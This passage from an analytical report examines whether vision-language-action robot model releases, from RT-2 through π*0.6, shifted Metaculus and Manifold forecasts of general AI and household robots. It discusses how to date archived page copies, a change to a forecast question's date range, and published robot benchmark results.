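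You can also look for changes in the forecasts before considering the release. *Kairosis* (2024) does this with Bayesian change point detection. For each possible date, its method estimates the probability that the forecasts before and after it come from different distributions. It then takes a weighted median of the forecasts, giving most weight to those made since the latest probable change. The method is meant to make the aggregate more accurate, and *Kairosis* reports that it outperforms standard methods in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

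The first half of the method could be adapted to robot questions. If the program placed the most probable change point within days of a release, without being given the release date, that would be considerably better evidence than two readings chosen from either side of it. This would require the date of every forecast, and a small question like the diaper one has too few forecasts for the method to find much.

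### Working out how old a copy is

All of this depends on knowing when a forecast was current, and the date an archive or search service stored the page can be much later. One copy of Metaculus's general-AI question has a storage date of October 2025 and shows 1,421 forecasters and a median of 29 November 2031. The copy from August 2025 shows 1,741 forecasters. The number of unique forecasters should hardly ever fall, so the copy dated October is almost certainly older.

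Storage dates can falsely suggest that a release moved a forecast. Going by those dates, the median moved from July 2032 to November 2031 between August and October 2025, which would look like a striking response to Gemini Robotics 1.5, the VLA that Google DeepMind released in September. But the other October copies have medians in 2033.

Metaculus' weak-AI question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, has a similar problem. A copy with a storage date of December 2024 shows 1,554 forecasters and a median of 11 December 2026, while a copy with a storage date of September 2025 shows 1,516 forecasters and a median of 12 November 2027. The forecast moved eleven months later if the copies are sorted by storage date, but eleven months earlier if they are sorted by forecaster count.

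Forecaster counts are therefore the best way to put copies in order, but Metaculus' newer pages round them, so every recent copy of the general-AI question shows "1.8k". Comment counts can then break the tie. The October 2025 copy has 622 comments, and the one Longterm Wiki fetched on 15 March 2026 has 650. Comment counts can fall slightly, though, because Metaculus removes the comments of users who close their accounts.

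Counts give only the order of the copies. The rest of the page can help date a copy, since a copy can't be older than the newest thing on it. The copy from around 30 October 2025 includes news articles from the previous day. The LEGO copy of 31 December 2024 has a banner inviting users to forecast the coming year before 1 January.

### The new date range on the general-AI question

Copies of the general-AI question from August and October 2025 give a closing date of 24 December 2199. By 15 March 2026, Metaculus had moved the closing date to 2080, and the chart in Longterm Wiki's copy ended in 2079. According to the Metaculus FAQ, such changes typically appear in the question's text and comments, so the exact day may be recorded there.

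The change could affect the median in several ways, and the most important depends on what Metaculus did with the probability that forecasters had put after 2080. The old range had an open upper end. In August 2025 the community gave a 1.4% chance to a date after 2199, so it must have given more to dates after 2080. If the new range is also open, Metaculus can keep that probability in a single "later than 2080" category, which would leave the median and the curve before 2080 unchanged.

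If Metaculus instead closed the range and scaled up the rest of the curve to fill the gap, the median would move earlier. With B as the new upper limit, the new median x would satisfy

$$F(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,F(B)$$

If 8% of the probability lay beyond 2080, the new median would be the date at which the old curve reached 46%. At the end of October 2025, the lower quartile was 13 October 2028 and the median was June 2033. Interpolating between them puts the 46% point in about September 2032, which is also the median in the March 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki. The 8% is only an assumption, and the match may be a coincidence, but the calculation shows that a technical change could move the median nine months without anybody revising a forecast.

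The weak-AI question offers a partial check because its range didn't change. A 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki still has an axis that runs to 2200. Between October 2025 and that copy, the weak-AI median moved from 9 May 2027 to 11 April 2028, about eleven months later, while the general-AI median moved earlier. The range edit may not explain the difference, since forecasters could, for example, have become more optimistic about robots. But anyone who wants to credit robot releases with the earlier general-AI date should first check whether that question's new range is open and whether its median jumped on the day of the edit.

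The other effects of the new range are probably smaller. Metaculus represents a forecast on a date question with 201 points along the axis. If the points are evenly spaced, they are almost eleven months apart on a range of 180 years and less than four months apart on a range of 60 years. Converting old forecasts to the new points might move a median by a few months. The year labels on the weak-AI question are concentrated in the 2020s, which implies a logarithmic axis with finer steps for early dates. If the general-AI question had the same kind of axis, the error would be even smaller.

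People who forecast after the edit also draw their curves on a different chart, so a slider setting that used to produce a long tail into the 22nd century may now produce a much shorter one. This would affect the community prediction gradually, as forecasters return, and would shift the upper quartile toward earlier dates more than the lower one.

The shorter lifetime also means that forecasts are withdrawn automatically after about six years instead of about 18, since the limit is ten percent of the lifetime. The first forecasts, from August 2020, could therefore have begun to expire in August 2026. They had almost no weight left by then, so their removal should hardly affect the median.

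### Where the full histories are

Metaculus keeps the complete history of each question's community prediction, but its programming interface requires a login token. Each entry in the history gives a start time, the median, the interval around it and the number of people contributing. The LEGO and diaper pages don't show that number. A user can also download a question's data as a ZIP archive of spreadsheet files, with both individual and aggregated forecasts. The download leaves out some data points by default, so anyone who wants a daily series has to switch that setting off.

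With the individual forecasts, a reader could calculate each person's drift and see whether a jump after a release came from people revising their forecasts or from new people joining. The interface also offers an unweighted aggregate. If the standard prediction jumps and the unweighted one barely moves, a small group of recent forecasters caused most of the change.

Some tokens may not give access to all of this. *Issue/4466/api access/manual testing* (lsabor, 2026), a draft change to the site's code, includes tests of whether users on "restricted", "benchmarking" and "unrestricted" tiers can see community predictions. This suggests that access depends on the type of account, though a draft isn't a policy. Older analysis scripts may also fail because Metaculus has renamed several fields, including the forecaster count.

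Manifold is more open. Its public interface lists each bet on a market with its time and the probability before and after it, which is enough to rebuild the full price history and see whether a jump came from one trader or many. The AGI Timelines Dashboard, a website that charts AGI forecasts from several platforms side by side, is useful for spotting a jump. But it charts the platforms' own aggregates, so finding out who changed their forecasts, and whether the question had changed, still requires the original data.

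## Forecasts from 2020 to mid-2024, before and after RT-2

The largest recorded move in Metaculus's general-AI forecast came before any vision-language-action model existed. The question opened in August 2020, and its median date drifted later through 2021. The median then moved about 25 years earlier within one year, and was already in the early 2030s when Google DeepMind presented RT-2 on 28 July 2023.

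### The fall of 2022 and early 2023

*Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 24 March 2023) reported that Metaculus users expected weak AGI in a little over two years and AGI in about ten. In the LessWrong comments on the post, a reader used code by Rylan Schaeffer to plot how the AGI forecast had changed over time and fitted a straight line to it. On that line, the predicted date moved 5.5 years earlier per calendar year, and it would meet the calendar date on 9 October 2025. An earlier download of the data had given a slope of 6.5 years per year and a crossing point about four months sooner.

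With those numbers, the predicted year Y at calendar time t is

$$Y(t) = 2025.77 + 5.5\,(2025.77 - t)$$

For the day of Leong's post, the line gives a forecast of late 2039, more than six years later than Metaculus' actual forecast of about 2033. The line is this far off even without extrapolation. It fits badly because the forecast rose and then fell, and a straight line averages the two movements.

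Other readers quickly noticed this in the comments on Leong's LessWrong post. One described the plot as an inverted V that rose through 2021 and suddenly reversed around December, and couldn't think of an event that month to explain it. Another commenter, Gabe M, then refitted the line to data from 2022 onward. In the new fit, the predicted date moved 16 years earlier per year, which implied that general AI would arrive on October 31, 2023. The new line matches the actual forecast for March 2023, which was mid-2033, but its extrapolation was wrong within eight months.

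Another commenter, dsj, objected that the choice of model can "preordain the conclusion". He thought the data could equally show one steep change in early 2022 followed by a nearly flat, noisy stretch. That is a fair criticism of the straight line, but the flat stretch is hard to reconcile with other readings. The general-AI median was 2040 when the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament closed in autumn 2022, and it fell by about seven more years before Leong's post. Another comment pointed out that the plot was too noisy to place the turning point in a particular month.

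Extrapolating a forecast is also odd in principle, because anyone who expects their own date to be five years earlier next year already has a reason to change it today. A commenter mentioned this argument, often summed up as "update all the way", and replied that the public had only recently been able to try the new language models. He thought outsiders without direct access couldn't tell a working system from an overhyped one. If many forecasters think like this, a chatbot they can try should change their forecasts more than a robot controller they can't.

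The last general-AI forecast before RT-2 comes from The Decoder's news article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. It gives a median of October 2031, compared with mid-2057 a year earlier. For the separate weak-AI question, it reports January 2026, compared with October 2042 a year earlier. The article attributes the change mainly to language models.

The article was written no later than 18 July 2023, ten days before RT-2, when the Lifeboat Foundation (2023), a futurist organisation, reposted it. It mentions GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, so it can't be much earlier than that spring. According to the forum discussion *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), the weak-AI median dropped from about 2042 to 2036 around 12 April 2022. If the median was still at October 2042 "about a year ago", the article probably dates from around April 2023, some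 three months before RT-2.

In the same discussion, a participant, Greg Colbourn, noted that the median had been 2032 in August 2020 and 2047 by October 2021. His figures fit the weak-AI question, whose median The Decoder puts at 2050 in early 2020. That median therefore moved 18 years earlier, then 15 years later, then about 20 years earlier, all in little more than three years. The passing of time can explain only a little over one year of the 15-year shift.

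The fall also brought the two questions closer together. In spring 2022, the general-AI median was almost 15 years later than the weak-AI median. A year later, still before RT-2, it was less than six years later. The general-AI question adds the model car and a much harder Turing test, so the gap is a rough measure of how much longer the crowd thought those requirements would take. Some forecasters may have concluded that the methods behind language models would work for robots too, in which case RT-2 would have confirmed what their forecasts already assumed.

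The waiting times support a different interpretation. Between the two dates, the expected wait for weak AI fell from about 20 years to under three, a factor of seven, while the wait for general AI fell from about 35 years to eight and a half, a factor of four. By that measure, forecasters thought progress on general AI's extra requirements was harder to speed up, so a robot release could have had more effect on the forecast.

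Probably few forecasters compared the questions this closely. In a forum thread, *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, a participant quoted a general-AI date of 2038, which fits the forecast from the winter of 2022–23. He couldn't understand why Metaculus forecasts put 11 years between weak and general AI but only about ten months between the first AGI and superintelligence. Someone replied that people had pointed out this inconsistency at least twice, but it remained. Another commenter was more dismissive, arguing that nobody had ever shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such long periods for an unprecedented event.

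### What RT-2 added

RT-2 succeeded RT-1, Google's 2022 robot controller. Both learned from the same demonstrations, which Google staff recorded with 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. RT-1 was a fairly small network, with 35 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and did not start out as a vision-language model. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) built RT-2 from two large vision-language models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E, which they trained to output robot movements as text.

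RT-2's training data presented each moment of a robot demonstration as a question and an answer. The question was the camera image and a sentence asking what action the robot should take to carry out an instruction, such as picking up a can. The answer was a string of eight numbers encoding a movement, such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the developers could use those. PaLM-E did not, so they overwrote its 256 least-used tokens. When the model controls a robot, the software restricts it to the movement tokens so that it can't answer with a sentence.

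The developers also kept training the model on web images and text alongside the robot data. This method, which they call co-fine-tuning, was intended to stop the model from forgetting what it learned from the web. Robot data made up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, too many to run on the robot, so it ran in a data centre and sent the robot one to three movement commands per second.

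Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials. On tasks like those in the demonstrations, the two versions of RT-2 succeeded 91% and 93% of the time, about as often as RT-1, at 92%. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, both versions averaged 62%, against 32% for RT-1. In the hardest settings, such as an office desk with monitors on it, they succeeded 35% and 33% of the time, against 14% for RT-1.

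A second set of tests used instructions that the demonstrations couldn't have taught, such as pushing a drinks can onto a picture of a heart or moving a banana near the sum of two plus one. The PaLI-X version of RT-2 succeeded in 60% of these trials and RT-1 in 17%. The PaLI-X version's success rate was 82% with symbols and 25% with arithmetic.

The team also trained smaller versions and varied the training method, and the results support the explanation that web knowledge made the difference. A 5-billion-parameter network trained without web data averaged 9% success in unfamiliar conditions. The same network with web pretraining reached 42% after further training on robot data alone and 44% on robot and web data together (co-fine-tuning). At 55 billion parameters, the corresponding figures were 52% and 63%. Most of the gain therefore came from pretraining, and mixing in web data afterward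 helped noticeably only in the larger model.

But the robot learned no new physical movements from the web. It applied the skills from its demonstrations to new objects and instructions. Those skills were mostly picking things up, putting them down, knocking them over and opening or closing drawers. Brohan and colleagues list tasks it did badly, including grasping an object by its handle, wiping with a towel, using tools and folding. In tabletop pushing tests, it moved to the correct pen but then let it roll off the table.

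That list overlaps heavily with the skills needed for the model-assembly criterion. The success rates were also far too low for a long job. At 62% per action, a robot that can't correct its mistakes has less than a 1% chance of completing ten actions in a row.

RT-2 was better evidence about the unity rule, because a single network handled both language and movement. But the experiments measured only how well the model controlled robots, not how it would have done on the academic exam or the programming problems after its robot training.

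### Open X-Embodiment and OpenVLA

RT-2 had learned from one type of robot, and data from one laboratory is usually narrow. In October 2023, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories in *Open X-Embodiment*, with more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot. They retrained RT-1 and RT-2 on data from nine kinds of robot arm and ran 3,600 trials on six robots. Where data was scarce, the retrained RT-1 had an average success rate 50% higher than the laboratories' own methods, but where data was plentiful it did worse than the original RT-1 (73% against 92% on Google's robot). The retrained RT-2, called RT-2-X, was a larger model and did better with the mixed data. On skills absent from the Google robot's data but present in another robot's, it succeeded 75.8% of the time, against 27.3% for RT-2. When the team removed that other robot's data from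 training, the rate fell to 42.8%, which is good evidence that the skills had transferred between robots. RT-2-X was no better than RT-2 with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. The team didn't test it on a robot missing from the training data, and most of the pooled recordings involved picking and placing.

Most researchers found vision-language-action models hard to study because Google DeepMind had not released RT-2 or RT-2-X. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an alternative in June that anyone could download. The model had 7 billion parameters, combined the Llama 2 language model with two image-processing networks, and learned from 970,000 of the pooled demonstrations. Its developers compared it with RT-2-X on 29 tasks, using 170 trials per model on one robot and 60 on another. OpenVLA's success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher overall, even though it was about an eighth of the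 size. It led on the first robot, while the two models were about equal on the second. With only 60 trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about six points, so the second test couldn't have detected a small difference. RT-2-X was better at instructions that depended on web knowledge. Other laboratories could adapt OpenVLA to a new task with 10 to 150 demonstrations, and a less computationally demanding method needed a single graphics processor for 10 to 15 hours. OpenVLA still had serious weaknesses for a task like assembling a model kit. It used one image at a time and had no memory of earlier ones, was too slow for quick two-handed work, and typically succeeded less than 90% of the time, even on the fairly simple tasks in the tests.

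In the OpenVLA team's comparison, RT-2-X clearly outperformed two controllers that had not started from vision-language models, including the retrained RT-1. This is only a partial outside check on the claims for RT-2, because some team members did part of the work at Google DeepMind, which also gave the team access to RT-2-X. Even so, by mid-2024 a well-informed forecaster had reasonable evidence that web pretraining helped robots deal with unfamiliar things, but very little evidence of better manual skill.

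### The readings on either side of RT-2

The next reading after The Decoder's comes from a stored copy of the general-AI question with 1,421 forecasters. The copy's storage date, October 2025, is certainly wrong. Metaculus then gave a median of 29 November 2031, with quartiles of 2 June 2027 and 23 April 2042 and a 2.3% chance of a date after 2199.

The forecaster count gives a good estimate of the copy's real date. Metaculus showed 1,437 forecasters on 22 December 2024, so the copy, which shows 1,421, must be older. By 22 February 2025 the count had reached 1,499, an average gain of one forecaster a day. At that rate, the count would have been 1,421 on about 6 December 2024, and at a third of that rate, in early November. The copy therefore most likely dates from November or early December 2024, shortly after Physical Intelligence released π0.

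| Date of reading | General-AI median | Weak-AI median |
|---|---|---|
| About spring 2022 | Mid-2057 | October 2042 |
| Autumn 2022 | 2040 | – |
| 24 March 2023 | About 2033 | About mid-2025 |
| Probably April 2023, at the latest 18 July | October 2031 | January 2026 |
| *28 July 2023: RT-2* | | |
| Probably November or early December 2024 | 29 November 2031 | – |
| December 2024 | 1 January 2032 | 11 December 2026 |

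The median forecast for general AI moved only about six weeks later between the last reading before RT-2 and the first one after it. But those readings are about 19 months apart, and Open X-Embodiment, OpenVLA, several generations of language models and probably π0 also came out in that time. No reading is close enough to RT-2's release on 28 July 2023 to show whether RT-2 moved the forecast.

If the yearly chance had stayed constant, the passing of 19 months would have pushed the forecast later by anywhere from zero to about a year and a half. Because the forecast changed little, the crowd seems to have become somewhat more optimistic than passing time alone would predict, by up to about a year and a half. Language models are at least as good an explanation for this modest shift as robots.

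Two readings so far apart can miss a large swing between them, as they do on the weak-AI question. Its median was January 2026 in The Decoder's article, then November 2027 and December 2026 in the two later copies, ordered by forecaster count. The general-AI median may have swung similarly, including a drop in August 2023 that later forecasts reversed.

Most of the forecasters were also new. The Decoder counted 747 on the weak-AI question, and by December 2024 there were more than twice as many. Metaculus' weighting would have given practically no influence to any of the original 747 who hadn't updated since that count. The general-AI question probably gained newcomers in much the same way, so its forecasts before and after RT-2 come largely from different people, or from people who returned and updated.

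Between the two copies from late 2024, the number of forecasters rose from 1,421 to 1,437. The median moved about a month later, but the upper quartile moved almost a year later, from April 2042 to April 2043. The 16 newcomers would have held about a fifth of the total weight, so a one-year shift in the upper quartile doesn't show that forecasters in general changed their minds about the distant future.

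Comparing the two questions gives slightly better evidence about robots. The gap between their medians was about five years and nine months in spring 2023 and just over five years in December 2024. It narrowed by about eight months because the weak-AI median moved 11 months later and the general-AI median moved less than three months later. A forecaster would expect the gap to narrow if VLAs had made the robot requirement look easier. But the change is small compared with the two-year swing in the weak-AI median alone, and a change of mind about the Turing test would have had the same effect.

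Forecasters' comments could show whether a model changed their forecasts. David Johnston, for example, explained that Gato had moved his date by eight years. No similar comment about RT-2 has turned up, though some of the more than 600 comments posted on the general-AI question by late 2025 may discuss it. Most forecasters could only read about RT-2 and watch videos of it, which is a weaker reason to change a forecast than trying a chatbot. OpenVLA removed part of that obstacle, but testing it properly still required a robot.

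## From π0 to the end of 2025

Physical Intelligence released π0 on 31 October 2024, focusing on the manual skill that RT-2 and OpenVLA had lacked. Over the following year, the company and its competitors showed robots that folded laundry, tidied bedrooms in unfamiliar homes and improved through practice. But during 2025, Metaculus's forecast date for general AI moved later, and Manifold's traders became less confident that anyone would build a dependable household robot before 2030.

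### π0: laundry, eggs and cardboard boxes

RT-2's robot received one to three commands a second, which is too few for quick two-handed work. π0 generates 50 movements at once and can control a robot at up to 50 commands a second. As Black, Brown and colleagues describe in *$\pi_0$* (2024), it combines a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model with a 300-million-parameter network that produces the movements by flow matching. They trained it on about 10,000 hours of the company's own demonstrations, covering seven robot set-ups and 68 tasks, and on public recordings, including Open X-Embodiment.

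After the model had learned from all of this data, the team trained it further on careful demonstrations of a single task. The simplest tasks needed about 5 hours of demonstrations, and the hardest needed 100 or more. Black and colleagues argue that the robot needs both kinds of data. Careful demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a robot trained on them alone doesn't learn how to recover from mistakes. Lower-quality demonstrations include plenty of recoveries but don't teach the robot to work fluently.

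Physical Intelligence ran the tests itself, with ten trials per task, scored from 0 to 1 with partial credit. Before any task-specific training, π0 was nearly perfect at folding a flat T-shirt and at the easier of two table-clearing tasks. It beat OpenVLA and a smaller controller, Octo, which the team had trained on the same data. The comparison wasn't quite even, because OpenVLA was trained for fewer steps and doesn't plan several movements at once. But a version of π0 with no more training than its rivals also beat them.

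After task-specific training, the team tested π0 on much harder tasks, some of which took up to 20 minutes. The robots took crumpled clothes from a bin and folded them, unloaded a dryer, cleared a lunch table, packed eggs into a carton, filled and closed a takeaway box, and assembled a cardboard box from a flat sheet. π0 scored more than half the maximum on every task. These averages don't show how reliable the robots were, because an average of 0.5 on the lunch table could mean that the robot cleared half of it every time or all of it every other time. Black and colleagues acknowledge that not all the tasks worked reliably and that nobody can yet predict how much data would make one nearly perfect.

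The cardboard box is the closest of these tasks to a model kit. The robot has to bend the sheet the right way, hold one part down while folding another, and retry folds that fail. But a whole kit would take much longer to teach in the same way. A hundred hours of demonstrations gives 300 repetitions of a 20-minute task. If a person needed 50 hours to build the Ferrari (a guess for illustration), 300 repetitions would take 15,000 hours, more than all the demonstrations Physical Intelligence had recorded for π0. The real total would probably be lower, since many steps in a kit are alike.

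In an IEEE Spectrum article, a roboticist warned against reading too much into laundry videos. He thought basic folding was in a "sweet spot" for current techniques, and that general-purpose robots would need new ones. Developers couldn't get robots to fold laundry at all a few years earlier, so this is real progress, but it is weak evidence about whether robots can handle screws and glue.

### Helix and Gemini Robotics

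Figure released Helix, its VLA for a humanoid's upper body, on 20 February 2025. Google DeepMind followed in March with Gemini Robotics. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) claims that the model moves smoothly, reacts quickly and copes with new rooms, objects and instructions. The model needed extra training for its most delicate skills, such as folding an origami fox and playing a game of cards. Extra training also let it control a humanoid or a two-armed robot that was new to it. It could learn some short tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations. These are all the company's own results.

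Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, considers this typical. It thinks most robot demonstrations show machines that developers have tuned for particular tasks and settings. Reliability drops when a task has more steps or takes place in more varied settings, such as homes. Epoch AI cautions against assuming that a skill transfers to new situations unless a developer shows that it does.

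The Gemini Robotics team also tested whether the underlying models understood physical scenes, using its own test, ERQA, which has 400 multiple-choice questions about images. The questions cover, for example, how objects fit together in space, what state they are in and what action comes next. Some of the images come from MECCANO, a collection of videos of people building a toy motorbike, so the test is unusually close to the model-assembly criterion. The best Gemini 2.0 model answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 50.5% when told to reason step by step, though both scores include some lucky guesses.

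A version of Gemini that the team trained for such problems did much better at some of them. When asked to point to a named part of an object in a photograph, it found the right area 71% of the time, compared with 46% for the standard Gemini 2.0 Flash. A robot working from a booklet would need to do this hundreds of times, often with parts that look almost the same, so at 71% accuracy it would need another way to check its choices.

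### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence tested whether a robot could work in a home it had never been in. The model, π0.5, first writes the next small step, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025, *$\pi_{0.5}$*) trained it on about 400 hours of demonstrations by wheeled, two-armed robots in around 100 homes. But 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from elsewhere, including fixed robot arms, laboratory recordings and the web.

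Black and colleagues took the robots to three real homes that weren't in the training data and gave them ten trials at each of three tasks: putting items in a drawer, dishes in a sink and laundry in a basket. Many of these jobs lasted two to five minutes, and they report that the robots succeeded consistently. They also describe kitchen and bedroom cleaning that lasted 10 to 15 minutes. They built mock rooms for more controlled comparisons, with bed-making as a fourth task.

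One experiment varied the number of places in the mobile robots' training data from 3 to 104, while keeping the amount of data the same. Performance generally improved with more places. With 104, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms. Performance fell significantly when the team left out the data from other kinds of robot. Web data made no significant difference to the chores overall, but it helped considerably when the robot had to find a kind of object missing from its training data. Similarly, in the RT-2 results, web knowledge helped robots recognise things but not move better.

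The team also compared ways of choosing the robot's next step. π0.5 did better when it chose its own steps than when a human expert chose them, and GPT-4, choosing from a list of common steps, did worst. For the general-AI question, this is weak evidence against connecting a chatbot to a separate robot controller, although later language models might do better.

The scores are difficult to convert into a failure rate. In the dishes task, the robot gets one point for picking up each of four dishes and one for placing each in the sink. A robot that drops one dish beside the sink in every trial scores seven out of eight, or 88%, but never finishes the task. The team also left out trials that it cancelled because of robot failures, time limits or other causes. That may be reasonable when comparing two models, but a householder would count a breakdown halfway through as a failure.

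Black and colleagues list several remaining problems. The robot had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, its own arm could hide the spill it was wiping, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly. π0.5 also accepts only fairly simple instructions and remembers little of what it has seen. These last two weaknesses matter most for the model-assembly criterion, which involves a long booklet and hidden parts.

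The July 2026 review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* calls the home trials a notable demonstration but points out that the company chose the conditions and reported its own results, which nobody had independently reproduced.

### Learning from practice

In September 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 1.5, which adds a written reasoning step before the robot moves, much as π0.5 first generates a text description of its next small task. In November, Physical Intelligence released π\*0.6, which learns from its own attempts as well as from demonstrations. This is a more direct attempt to make robots reliable, because a robot's failures show where it needs more training.

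The method in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) is called RECAP. The developers first use demonstrations to train the VLA and a separate network that estimates how well an attempt is going. The robot then practises, and people correct it when necessary. For each movement, the developers calculate an advantage A, which measures how much better things went than the estimating network had expected. They turn it into a simple label:

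$$I_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A(o_t, a_t) > \varepsilon_\ell \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here o_t is what the robot observes at time t, a_t is the movement it makes, and ε_ℓ is a threshold for task ℓ. The VLA trains on good and bad movements together, with each movement's label as part of the input. When the robot is in use, the developers supply the label for a good movement, so the network generates the kind of movement that has gone well before.

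An earlier approach set the threshold at zero for every task and strengthened the label's influence while the robot was working. The π\*0.6 team found that this could push the robot towards extreme, aggressive movements, so it adjusted the threshold instead.

In the earlier example of a 500-step kit, the robot's chance of finishing depended on how often it made errors and how often it repaired them. Practice with corrections could improve both rates. But the method requires many attempts at the same task, and those are easier to collect for a five-minute chore than for a kit that takes days.

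### The general-AI date moved earlier, then later

π0 had no visible effect on the general-AI question, whose median stayed around the end of 2031 in the weeks after the release. The large movements came in 2025.

| Date of copy | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably November or early December 2024 | 1,421 | 2 June 2027 | 29 November 2031 | 23 April 2042 |
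| 22 December 2024 | 1,437 | – | 1 January 2032 | April 2043 |
| 22 February 2025 | 1,499 | 10 October 2026 | 4 April 2030 | 18 April 2038 |
| 9 August 2025 | 1,741 | 28 November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 |
| October 2025, day uncertain | About 1,800 | – | October 2033 | – |
| About 30 October 2025 | About 1,800 | 13 October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |

Between 22 December and 22 February, the median moved 21 months earlier. Helix was the only main VLA release in that window, and Figure released it two days before the February copy, which left a few dozen forecasters little time to respond. π0 had already been out for seven weeks by 22 December. OpenAI's announcement of the reasoning model o3 on 20 December is a more plausible cause.

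Even so, a fairly small group could have produced the change. The question gained 62 forecasters in those two months. Under Metaculus' weighting, forecasts not updated since 22 December would have held at most about 44% of the weight by the February copy.

The reversal is more interesting for robots because it spans the releases of Gemini Robotics and π0.5. The Metaculus median moved from 4 April 2030 on 22 February to July 2032 by 9 August, a shift of about 27 months. If the February curve put no probability before 22 February, passing time could account for up to 11 of those months. That leaves a delay of at least 16 months, whereas robot progress should have made the median earlier.

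Stale forecasts can't explain this. By August, forecasts not revised since 22 February would have held less than 5% of the weight, so nearly all of the community prediction came from people who forecast when three major VLAs were new or forthcoming. These people could have taken robot news into account, though they may not have followed it.

The Metaculus median had moved another 11 months, to June 2033, in a copy from about 30 October. Passing time explains at most five months of that change. Another copy from October has a median of October 2033. The general-AI date was therefore two to three and a half years later than it had been just before Gemini Robotics, depending on the reading used.

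The releases themselves probably did not cause the delay. Someone who had expected a kit-building robot by 2026 could reasonably have seen π0.5's trouble with drawers as bad news. But the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile all moved later, which fits a general loss of confidence in fast AI progress better than a reaction to particular robots. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days before the August copy, too late to explain most of the move by then.

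The weak-AI question gives a partial check. Its median moved ten months later, from 11 December 2026 in December 2024 to 17 October 2027 in the copy from about 30 October 2025. The general-AI median moved 17 months later over the same period, so the gap between them widened from just over five years to about five years and eight months. If VLAs had made forecasters much more confident about the model-assembly criterion, the gap should have narrowed. But the change isn't much larger than the general-AI question's ordinary four-month swings, so it is only weak evidence that forecasters had come to see robots as a bigger obstacle.

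### The household-robot market fell

Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* is a better place to look for an effect, because its outcome doesn't depend on exams or Turing tests. It requires a robot to complete, before 2030, at least five whole chores from a list of cleaning, laundry, dishwashing, cooking, plant care and pet care. The robot may fail no more than 5% of the time, counting any error that a person has to fix, and can take up to five times as long as a person. Independent reviews or good case studies must document its work in real homes, and the market's creator makes the final decision.

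Physical Intelligence's home trials could not have established this even if every one had succeeded. A robot that fails a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of ten successes in a row. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence would take 59 successes in a row. The chores are also larger than the tasks in the trials. "Laundry", for example, includes sorting, washing, drying, folding, ironing and putting the clothes away.

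Robots might be able to meet the speed condition. It allows them five times as long as a person, and Epoch AI estimates that they typically take three to ten times as long.

If the yearly chance is constant, drift from passing time should lower the market's price from P₀ at time t₀ to this price at a later time t:

$$P(t) = 1 - (1 - P_0)^{(D-t)/(D-t_0)}$$

where D is the deadline. On 17 January 2025, the market stood at 67% with just under five years left, which implies a chance of about 20% per year. The fourth column below shows what the price should have been if nothing but time had changed, and the last column shows the yearly chance implied by the actual price.

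| Date of copy | Traders | Price | Expected from January price | Implied yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2025 | 560 | 67% | 67% | 20% |
| 12 July 2025 | 599 | 52% | 63% | 15% |
| 24 November 2025 | 636 | 53% | 60% | 17% |
| 16 December 2025 | 640 | 49% | 60% | 15% |

If traders expected the same chance of the event each year, the passage of time alone should have lowered the price to about 60% by mid-December, leaving about ten points of the fall unexplained. If they expected the chance to rise steadily from almost nothing, the price should have fallen only to about 66%, leaving 17 points unexplained.

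All of the unexplained fall happened by July. Helix, Gemini Robotics and π0.5 came out in the same six months, so if they encouraged traders, something else outweighed that effect. After July, the market fell by almost exactly the amount expected from the passage of time. Starting from 52% on 12 July, the formula gives 48% or 49% for mid-December, and the Manifold market was at 49%.

Manifold showed 53% on 24 November, about four points above that path, a week after π\*0.6 and some six weeks after Figure presented its Figure 03 humanoid. The price was back on the path by 16 December, and the total amount bet had hardly changed. A few modest bets can move the price by four points, so this isn't good evidence that either release had an effect.

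The market had risen before it fell. In a comment from late 2024 or early January 2025, a trader asked why the price had gone from 40% to 60% since August. π0 was released during that period, but nobody answered the trader directly. Other comments from around the same time mention the Figure 02 humanoid, the robot company 1X and OpenAI's o1-preview, but not π0. One trader who mentioned o1-preview thought a household robot was "pretty much a given", gave about even odds that it would arrive the following year, and expected price to be the main obstacle. π0 may have contributed to the rise, but the comments suggest that traders paid more attention to humanoids and language models.

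Traders disagreed about how much better software would help. One argued that software was the only bottleneck, because a person operating a robot by remote control can already do nearly all the chores. If that is right, VLAs provide what robots lack, and each good release should raise the price. Another argued that nobody had built a household device with several motors in series that was as reliable as an ordinary appliance. On this view, grease, dirty sensors and worn cables will cause trouble long after the software works, and a new VLA should hardly affect the price.

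The market's wording slightly favours optimists, because a few expensive, well-maintained robots might be enough. It sets no price limit, and traders disputed whether the robot has to be on sale. But a robot still has to satisfy users in real homes, which is difficult if it needs a technician every week.

Videos persuaded only some traders. One thought Figure 03's presentation showed almost all the required skills. Another replied that the company could have prepared the tasks, trained the robot for them and filmed several takes. A third thought the clips showed progress on laundry but were little evidence of reliability. Earlier in 2025, when the price was near 60%, a sceptic had written that he would change his forecast when robots performed well in arbitrary or unexpected places. By that standard, π0.5's trials in unfamiliar homes should have counted for more than an edited video, but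 none of the traders' comments mention them.

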